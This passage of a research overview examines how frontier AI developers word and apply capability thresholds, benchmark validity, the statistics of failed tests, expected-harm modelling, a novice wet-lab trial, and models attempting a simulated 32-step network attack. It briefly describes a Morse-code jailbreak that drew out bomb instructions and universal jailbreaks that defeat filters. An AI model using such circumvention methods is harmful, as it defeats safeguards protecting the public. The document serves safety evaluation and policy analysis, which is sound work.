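- **Indirect causes.** The policy counts only devastation that a model directly causes, which leaves out contributions such as an AI arms race that makes a war more likely.
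- **Unexplained numbers.** The policy gives no rigorous reason for the number of deaths or the amount of damage at which it draws the line. A company that wanted a lower grade for its model could argue for a higher line.

The unexplained numbers are probably the smallest problem for the grading. A model that could help a novice start a pandemic would cross the threshold whether it was set at 10,000 deaths or 100,000. Indirect causes are harder to handle, because a definition broad enough to include arms races would cover things that no test of a model could measure.

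Kasirzadeh also doubts that red-teaming can support a grade. Testers may be less skilled or inventive than real attackers, they can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and customers will use the model in ways the testers did not anticipate. Accountability is also a problem when a dangerous model receives too low a grade, because the developer does the grading and may have considered only a narrow set of threats. Kasirzadeh suggests tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its classifications. This is a reasonable idea, but someone would have to establish the correct grade afterwards, and unless a disaster had occurred, they would have to use the same kind of tests.

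The remaining problem, that the levels are open-ended, is the most relevant to the comparison with biosafety. Biosafety levels stop at four, whereas Anthropic's scale continued past the undefined ASL-4 to a provisional "ASL-N", for systems such as those that could survive for a long time against human resistance. Kasirzadeh argues that such a scale can become a moving target and encourage complacency, because a developer can always assign the hard safeguards to a vague future level. An open-ended scale also implies that safeguards can keep improving as fast as capabilities do, which nobody has shown.

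A more basic difficulty is that nobody can check a test against a level that has no description. ASL-4 had none in 2023, so if a model had scored 40% on a test for it, there would have been no fact about whether the test had classified the model correctly.

In Anthropic's defence, a fixed top level does not show that anyone has measured the danger. A virus ten times worse than Ebola would still go into BSL-4, because biologists have not defined anything stricter. An AI developer could also set a top level by declaring ASL-4 to be the last, without making its tests any better. Kasirzadeh wants researchers, ethicists and policymakers to discuss whether to keep the scale open-ended or look for reliable upper bounds. Her paper is a conceptual argument about version 1.0, and she does not test how consistently evaluators would have applied it. Now that Anthropic uses ASLs only for safeguards, most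 of her objections apply to the capability thresholds instead.

### Construct validity

Validity is a problem for individual tests as well as for the policy. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), AI benchmarks (sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) measure abstract things indirectly, unlike rulers and scales. The paper sets out Wallach and colleagues' steps for getting from a broad concept to a precise definition, then to an instrument and finally to a number.

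For biological weapons, the broad concept might be "helps people make weapons". The precise definition might be how much the model raises the chance that a biology graduate with six months and a small laboratory produces a particular virus. The instrument might be 300 written questions about laboratory procedure, and the number might be a score of 70%. Each step can introduce errors that the score does not reveal.

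*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how well benchmark designers handle these steps. The study narrowed 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and 29 experts answered a set of questions about each. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

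The percentages are rough, because two experts who reviewed the same article agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies had released without peer review. These may include many of the tests for dangerous capabilities, and they could be better or worse than the academic ones. But the review shows that good conferences have not required evidence that a benchmark measures the right thing before publishing it.

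One way to look for that evidence is to check whether tests of the same thing agree. Two kitchen scales should put the same bags of flour in the same order, even if one reads slightly too high. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models scored too much alike and four that were sensitive to prompt format, leaving 48.

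Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly agreed with each other, but tests of the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly, and some produced rankings that were nearly unrelated or even reversed. The scoring method also had a large effect, as benchmarks that used another language model to grade free-text answers tended to produce similar rankings even when they were meant to measure different things.

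In one question from a bias test, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on this test matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

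These findings are partly encouraging for capability tiers, because the capability tests agreed with each other more than the safety tests did. But reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with each other, so they may all be measuring a model's general ability, while a threshold for biological weapons concerns a much more specific skill. Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement between safety tests as proof that the tests are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. They also used only single-turn tasks that software could score, which are very different from a trial of novices in a laboratory.

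Their attempt to reproduce earlier results was less encouraging. On the four benchmarks that were sensitive to format, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those of an earlier study, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is probably because the earlier study put worked examples in the prompt and they did not. On ten other benchmarks the correlation was 0.74. The comparison covered just three models, so neither figure is precise, but a model's tier should not depend on a choice as small as whether to include examples.

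*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis by one of the reviewers of the 445 benchmarks, tries to separate specific capabilities from general ability. Psychologists use statistical models that explain a person's scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. When researchers apply this method to language models, the main hidden ability turns out to be largely a stand-in for the size of the model. Scaling laws predict performance from size but ignore measurement error in the scores.

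Kearns combined the scaling laws with the psychologists' model, so that an AI system's size influences its hidden capabilities, which produce its scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model fitted better than the psychologists' version and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling laws. This is useful progress, but it predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores and does not show that any of them predict what an attacker could do.

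That link is especially doubtful for biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory, and that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences by using simple features such as their length. Trials with people have started to examine the link. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), help from language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory and, based on the results, warns that knowledge tests may overestimate the practical effect.

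An imperfect test is easier to defend as a measure of progress than as a way to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A thermometer that reads low by an unknown amount will still show that water is heating up, but not whether it is about to boil. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that evaluations have always had flaws and only need to be a useful proxy for progress, which is the best defence of imperfect tests. It also notes that after repairing a benchmark, testers must rerun older models before they can compare them with new ones. These are good reasons to keep flawed tests that show whether models are improving.

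### Why a failed attempt proves little

Tiers rely heavily on negative results, because a developer that wants lighter safeguards has to argue that its model cannot do something. Suppose testers run a model ten times on a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 26%. So at 95% confidence, ten failures are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

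With no successes in 100 runs, the limit falls to about 3%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs, all of them failures. Even a 3% rate may not be very reassuring, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Both limits assume that the test drew out the model's full ability. A model might succeed 20% of the time with a certain software tool and never without it. Testers who don't supply the tool could run the model 1,000 times, see it fail every time, and report with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 0.3%. That would be correct for the model without the tool, but an attacker who had the tool would succeed 20% of the time.

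*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently provided instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code. The usual tests missed this, and people discovered it only after the system's release. No number of tests in plain English would have found it. The document concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

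A success is much stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. If a model completes the task once, it can do it, provided that the scoring was correct and the model had not memorised the answer in training. Similarly, the lack of known laboratory infections with H5N1 avian influenza does not show that the virus is harmless, and biologists know that it is dangerous because patients elsewhere have died of it. By contrast, an AI developer may have no evidence besides the model's failed attempts.

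### How far it helps that models are software

In some ways, software is much easier to study than a pathogen. A developer can copy a model exactly and run the copies thousands of times at little risk to anyone's health, which is impossible with infected volunteers. Because the copies are identical, unlike volunteers, the developer can also change one thing at a time, for example by giving only half of them a tool.

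This largely solves the problem of random error. A developer can feasibly run a short task three thousand times, so it can get the statistical limit on such a task as low as it likes. Another laboratory could also, in principle, test exactly the same model, though in practice it needs the developer's permission and has to know exactly what it is testing. Yu and colleagues recommend that testers record details such as the date of access, a digital fingerprint of the weights, the instructions given to the model and the version of any model that graded the answers, because a label like "GPT-4" is too vague for anyone to repeat the work.

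Copying does not reduce systematic error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that repeating any measurement reduces random error but not bias, and recommends independent measurements that use different instruments or principles. For AI, that could mean asking a second team to develop its own prompts and tools, or comparing a written test with a laboratory trial. If the two methods gave the same answer, that would be better evidence than another 10,000 runs of either one.

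Measuring uplift also requires real people, who can't be copied and are slow, expensive and different from one another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that evaluations with representative numbers of them are uncommon. The risk to health is also low only while the work stays on a computer. Researchers cannot ask novices to make a real biological weapon to check whether a test predicted their success, so they have to use harmless substitutes and judge how closely these resemble the real task.

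## How exactly are AI capability thresholds worded, and do they form levels?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their capability thresholds with terms such as "significantly" and "severe", which mostly leave the exact threshold to judgement. This makes it hard for testers to tell whether a model has crossed one. The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines, and some of their thresholds describe what a model can do while others describe the harm that would follow. The thresholds also don't fit well on a single scale, which is a problem for any system of numbered levels.

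### The current wording

Nine of the twelve company policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the testing group METR (formerly ARC Evals), contain capability thresholds. The three leading developers revise theirs often. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, which replaced a September 2025 version in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it.

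The table compares their thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's biological wording comes from AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and its general definition of "Critical" comes from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's cyber thresholds and the September 2025 version of Google's. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's makers, and a hardened system is a well-defended one.

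| Threshold | What it describes | Words that need judgement | Capability or outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons | "significantly", "basic", "serious potential" | Capability |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a new weapon | "functionally substitute", "well-resourced", "world-leading" | Capability |
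| OpenAI, High | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | "meaningful", "basic" | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical (general definition) | The model could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" | "unprecedented", "severe" | Mixed |
| Google, critical level (general definition) | The model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" if nothing limits its use | "heightened", "severe" | Capability, defined by its outcome |
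| **Cyber** | | | |
| Anthropic | No threshold | | |
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against "reasonably hardened targets" | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | "many", "hardened", "critical", "novel" | Capability |
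| Google, critical level | The model gives "sufficient uplift" with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "sufficient", "high impact", "severe" | Outcome |

The gap in Anthropic's row predates the 2026 rewrite. In March 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards, but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. Anthropic never set one, and the 2026 rewrite dropped the category.

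Much depends on how evaluators interpret the judgement words. In the earlier example of a hypothetical model that raises novices' chance of success from 2% to 8%, one evaluator could say that the model significantly helps them, because four times as many succeed. Another could say that it doesn't, because 92% still fail. Both accept the measurement, so more testing would not settle their disagreement over what "significantly" means.

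Biologists' risk groups are defined no more precisely than AI capability thresholds. But a biologist who is unsure what "usually" covers in a definition can look at the agents already in each group. AI evaluators have few such examples, and most are companies' decisions about their own models.

Anthropic defines some of the terms in its threshold for novel weapons. The weapons are those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the scarce experts might number in the hundreds. Testers can therefore focus on whether the model can do the expert's part of the work. The nearest equivalent in the March 2025 policy was whether a model could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which is harder to test because few testers have access to such a programme.

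The thresholds also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anterola and colleagues report that Google's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI and that OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no baseline. A model that is only slightly more helpful than the best models of 2023 could be a great improvement on the tools of 2021, so two companies could test the same model on the same tasks and report different amounts of uplift.

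Whether a threshold describes a capability or an outcome affects who can check it. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe capabilities, so a tester could in principle give the model a well-defended network and see whether it gets in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the company's first Critical cyber designation, paraphrases the threshold in similarly practical terms. Google's cyber threshold describes an outcome, so testers would need to know how well the model attacks, how many people would use it to attack, and how defenders would respond.

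Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's critical level. This might happen if it could break into well-defended companies, but those companies gained just as much from using it to find and fix their own security flaws. An outcome threshold such as Google's is closer to what people care about, and for that reason harder to test in a laboratory.

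Google and Anthropic both acknowledge these limits. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

### Thresholds without numbers

Loose wording matters more now that laws have begun to refer to these policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. A threshold that depends on the word "severe" is hard for a regulator to enforce.

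Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the commitments of twelve companies. They scored each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the reviewers published a score with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

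Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would have reached 54%.

One group of criteria concerns risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. A company might, for example, set its tolerance at a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then derive a pair of measurable limits from that tolerance. For instance, if a model scores above 60% on a certain test of weapons knowledge, filters must block 99.9% of attempts to obtain that knowledge. Risk modelling would have to show that the two limits together keep the risk within the tolerance.

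Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The reviewers found that thresholds often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, whether numerical or descriptive. Stelling and colleagues observe that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets an implicit one through its choice of safeguards. An implicit tolerance is harder for outsiders to examine, and they may not notice if the company relaxes it.

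These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company could be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. The reviewers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The standard was also partly their own, since one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the paper it came from. Biosafety manuals would probably score badly on risk tolerance too, since WHO's manual leaves the laboratory to decide what risk is acceptable.

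A company that adopted the best practices of all the companies assessed would score 75% in governance but 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes tolerances and thresholds. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying each other, but they would find less worth copying on thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because governance has precedents in other industries, while the methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

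### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues try to supply some of those methods. They want a common minimum threshold, with a shared way of measuring it, that companies could make stricter but not looser. Without one, they argue, a company whose thresholds are loose or impossible to check can claim to be about as safe as its rivals, and the rivals are then pressured to loosen theirs.

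For misuse, they propose to express every threshold as expected harm. For each route that an attacker might take:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each route with and without the AI model, then add up the differences. When an attack has several stages, its probability of success is the product of each stage's probability of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

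In a hypothetical type of ransomware attack, criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Without AI, they make 10,000 attempts a year. They get into the network in 50% of attempts, spread through it in 20% of those, and lock the important files in 20% of the attempts that spread, so 2% of all attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim $100,000, so the expected harm is 10,000 × 0.02 × $100,000, or $20 million a year.

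A new model makes attacks easier to launch, which raises the number of attempts to 15,000. It also helps attackers spread through networks, which raises the middle figure from 20% to 30% and the overall success rate to 3%. The expected harm rises by $25 million, to 15,000 × 0.03 × $100,000, or $45 million. Either change alone would have added only $10 million. A test of the model's skill would miss the effect of the additional attempts.

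These figures assume the paper's standard case, in which anyone can use the model through the developer's public service. For other kinds of release, the paper multiplies the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor. If the developer restricts the model to vetted customers and the factor is 0.1, the extra harm in the example falls to $2.5 million. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safety training or build the model into automated tools, and with a factor of 2 the extra harm rises to $50 million. With a limit of $10 million, the developer could offer this model to vetted customers but not to the public. The result therefore depends on how the model is released as well as what it can do, just as a biosafety level depends on the work being done as well as the pathogen.

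For cyberattacks, the authors can put real figures into the formula. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). They treat the losses people reported to the FBI in 2024, about one-thirtieth of that estimate, as a lower bound. Their evidence about capability comes from tests in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network, but they chose the attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors largely by their own judgement.

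On these assumptions, a developer with a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public-release level to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would cause about $67 billion of extra harm a year. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the figure would be about $13 billion, so a large error in the assumed cost of cybercrime would not change the conclusion about public release. Whether vetted access would be safe enough depends much more on the exposure factors, for which the evidence is weakest. The $1 billion benchmark is also an imperfect match, as the authors concede, because Californian law applies it to a single incident and they compare it with a year's total.

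The paper's proposed minimum threshold does not depend on these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed a 32-step attack on the simulated network at a rate distinguishable from zero, given a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. In April GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview six times, though an earlier report gave Mythos Preview only three. The harm model helps explain why this change matters, but according to the paper the threshold would stand without it.

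This threshold is much easier to check than "sufficient uplift". It applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero. This rule is meant to prevent a single lucky result from deciding the matter, but with the chosen type of interval (Clopper–Pearson), a single success is always enough. That is defensible, because a genuine success proves that the model can do the task. However, a model that succeeds 10% of the time still has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row and staying below the threshold by luck.

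The fixed token budget causes a similar difficulty. Performance rose by up to 59% when testers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and showed no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes the attack within the limit might finish it if a criminal paid for more tokens.

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biology but conclude that there is too little evidence to support a number. Cybercriminals attack constantly, so researchers can count incidents and survey victims, and they can also test models on realistic networks. Large biological attacks are extremely rare, and nobody can ethically run a realistic test of one from start to finish.

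To take invented numbers, suppose experts can agree only that there would be between one attempt every ten years and ten attempts a year, that between 0.1% and 10% would succeed, and that a success would kill between 10,000 and 10 million people. The expected harm is then between one death a year and ten million. A threshold based on such a wide range would mean little. For biology, the paper therefore uses the formula to identify which evidence is missing. For AI systems that automate AI research, it abandons expected harm and proposes watching for an unusual acceleration in AI progress.

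### Whether capabilities form levels

A system of levels needs thresholds that are precise and that also correspond to one another across different kinds of risk. In 2023 Anthropic assumed that they roughly did, since a model could qualify for ASL-3 through either misuse or autonomy. In October 2024 the company decided that the degree of autonomy it had specified did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and made that threshold a trigger for further testing instead.

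In March 2025 Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Indeed, in that month's policy a threshold's number did not always match the level of safeguards it required. CBRN-3, the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, required ASL-3 safeguards against both misuse and theft. AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, also required ASL-3 protection against theft, but instead of misuse safeguards it required a written case that the model's own goals would not cause a disaster.

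A single scale of levels would work if every model crossed the thresholds in the same order. But if one model crosses the biological threshold and not the cyber threshold, while another does the reverse, neither is at a higher level. The developer could apply the full set of safeguards to both, but biologists using the second model would then face restrictions against a danger it doesn't pose. Averaging the two abilities would be worse, since a model could be very dangerous in one field and still have an unremarkable average. Or the developer could grade each field separately, as OpenAI and Google do, and give up assigning one level to the whole model.

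Models can become uneven in this way because developers train them unevenly. Training a model intensively on programming will probably improve its hacking more than its virology, and removing dangerous biology from its training data may weaken only its abilities in that area. Abilities can diverge even within one field. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing ways to exploit software flaws, though its advantage in finding the flaws was less clear. They recommend tracking the two skills separately.

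Some evidence also supports using levels. Results from Desai and colleagues and from Kearns suggest that a general ability underlies many benchmark scores. If this ability also determined dangerous skills, models would cross the thresholds in much the same order, and an overall level would be a reasonable summary. That level might still be wrong for an unusual model that is much better at one dangerous task than its general ability suggests, and a safety system has to catch such a model.

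Ordering the thresholds within one field is easier, but not always straightforward. A model that meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks would almost certainly meet the High one. In some fields, including weapons, Google has added "Tracked Capability Levels" below its critical ones to cover significant but less than severe risks. Anthropic's two biological thresholds, which it no longer numbers, differ in both the user and the task. One concerns beginners and existing weapons, and the other concerns expert teams and new weapons. A specialised program for designing proteins might help the expert team a great deal but be no use to a beginner who doesn't know how to grow cells, so it could cross the supposedly higher threshold without crossing the lower one.

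Biosafety has the same problem, since a single grade has to cover infectiousness, routes of spread, severity and treatment. Laboratories normally handle live Nipah virus at BSL-4, for instance, even though it has spread between people much more often in some outbreaks than in others. A single grade loses such details, but this causes less trouble than it might because the precautions are general. A sealed cabinet contains any microbe placed in it, and a laboratory cannot build a new room for every combination of properties.

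Only some AI safeguards are general in this sense. Security that stops thieves from copying a model's weights prevents any misuse that would require a stolen copy, but a filter that blocks questions about growing viruses does nothing to stop a cyberattack. Google has several levels of security, but for safeguards on a model's use it has only a standard process, which staff adapt to each capability.

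## What happened when real models came near the thresholds?

Models have come near the thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Cyberattacks were the easiest to measure, because testers can watch a model break into a practice network. In biology, Anthropic brought in stronger safeguards in 2025 without establishing that its model needed them, and laboratory evidence since then has not settled whether it did. In AI research, Anthropic repeatedly had to reword its threshold, and in November 2026 it relied on forecasts to declare the threshold met.

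### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, covered helping people with basic technical training to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model had crossed this threshold, and its own rules did not require it to show this before activating the safeguards.

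Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough below every threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

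Under the new rule, Anthropic no longer waited for proof that a model had crossed a threshold before upgrading its safeguards. It had to upgrade them unless it could show that the model had not crossed it, so a 30% chance of a crossing, for example, would require an upgrade. In February 2026, Anthropic said that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, and that it had added the safeguards as a precaution because it was substantially unsure whether the models had passed them.

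The ASL-3 measures include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says it could introduce the measures at reasonable cost, and some other companies have adopted similar filters for biological weapons. The modest cost made it much easier to act without proof. It would have been harder to justify keeping the model off the market because of a 30% chance of danger.

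Anthropic also changed the standard shortly before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats the filters on almost any request) than from an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a company that writes its own standards can respond to an approaching threshold either by strengthening its safeguards or by narrowing what they have to do.

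Another drawback of acting without proof is that a precautionary rule can work inside one company and still do little to convince anyone outside it. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act too. But it could report only that it was unsure, and it acknowledges that this made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

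### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity".

This happens because quick tests mostly check for knowledge that is necessary for an attack but not sufficient. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing cells will probably not be much help to someone trying to grow a virus. If it answers every question correctly, that reason for reassurance is gone, but the person still has to do the laboratory work. The test also stops distinguishing between models once they answer nearly all of the questions correctly, because a model that is just good enough to do so will get the same score as one that is far more dangerous.

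The obvious remedy is to have people do actual laboratory work. Anthropic said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", but that the results remained ambiguous. It added that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the same month, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which matches that description well. It is unclear whether this is the trial that Anthropic supported, because Anthropic did not name the trial in its announcement, and a similar subject and date are not enough to identify it.

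Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly nine percentage points worse with the models to six points better. A gain of six points would have nearly doubled the novices' success rate.

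A standard formula gives the number of people that a trial needs in each group, *n*, to detect a rise in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power). For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 430 people per group. The two groups together would need about 860 novices, more than five times as many as took part.

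With about 77 people in each group, a trial has at best about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 5% to 10%. The true rate would have to rise to about 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Most people would probably call doubling the number of novices who succeed significant help, but a trial of this size would usually miss it.

The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. Hong and colleagues estimated that help from a model multiplied the chance of success on a task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a fall of about a quarter, no effect, and a rise to more than two and a half times the original rate.

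Small effects on single tasks can also add up to a large effect on a sequence. In a hypothetical sequence of three tasks with the same effect on each, a novice would be about 2.7 times as likely to finish all three if the multiplier per task were 1.4, but only about 0.4 times as likely if it were 0.74. The estimate for individual tasks is therefore compatible with the models more than doubling a novice's chances of finishing such a sequence or cutting them by more than half.

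The trial does provide evidence against a large effect. If the mid-2025 models had raised the success rate from about 7% to 30%, a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected it. But by February 2026 Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6, and a developer cannot assume that a result for one model applies to its successor, because the successor's extra ability is the reason for testing it.

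None of this makes the May 2025 decision look mistaken. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it couldn't rule out significant help to novices, and the trial doesn't rule it out either, since its results are compatible with a doubling of novices' success.

### Known weapons and new ones

In its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic calls its current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2. In the 2026 cards, it treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2.

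Treating CB-1 as reached largely removes the need to measure whether models have reached it. Anthropic already has the safeguards, and its policy for CB-1 is to maintain or improve them. If the company is wrong and its models don't help novices much, the downside is that the filters needlessly block some legitimate biology. Anthropic still has to check that the safeguards work.

A correct decision about a threshold does not guarantee that users face the intended protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, the report disclosed a gap in a classifier that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, though to no higher than "low".

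Applying CB-2 still requires judgement. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the test to whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to the changelog, the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern", meaning the kind of attack that worries the company.

There is a plausible reason for the new wording. If a shortage of experts stops most teams from developing a new weapon, a model that ends the shortage is much more dangerous than one that saves existing experts some time. But a model could help a team greatly without being a "substitute" for its experts. A model that let the team finish in one year instead of two, without replacing any of them, would not clearly meet the definition.

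Testing whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist also requires a different comparison from the one in the novice trial. Testers need to know whether the model's work is as good as the specialist's, and only a few hundred people may be able to judge that. Testers also need to check the whole job, because the threshold covers everything from designing an agent to using it. A model could match specialists on design and still be unable to guide a team through testing and production.

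Whether a model crosses CB-2 affects Anthropic's own safeguards less than one might expect. If one does, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the filters reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

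### Cyberattacks on a practice network

Cyber testers have a big advantage over biologists because they can let the model carry out the attack. On the 32-step practice network used by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a successful attack harms nobody, and the testers can see exactly how far the model got.

Claude Mythos Preview completed three attacks in ten runs and later six in ten, but these samples are too small to show that its success rate doubled. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six. If the true rate had been 45% both times, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

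Yet either result shows that the model can complete the attack, even though how often it succeeds is uncertain. The model works alone on the practice network, so no comparison group is needed to attribute its successes to it. In the novice trial, by contrast, nine people completed the core sequence, but nobody could tell whether the models had helped, because people sometimes succeed without them.

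Cyber testers can also narrow the uncertainty more easily. About 100 runs would give an interval of roughly ten percentage points either side of the result, and they are much easier to arrange than a trial with 860 novices.

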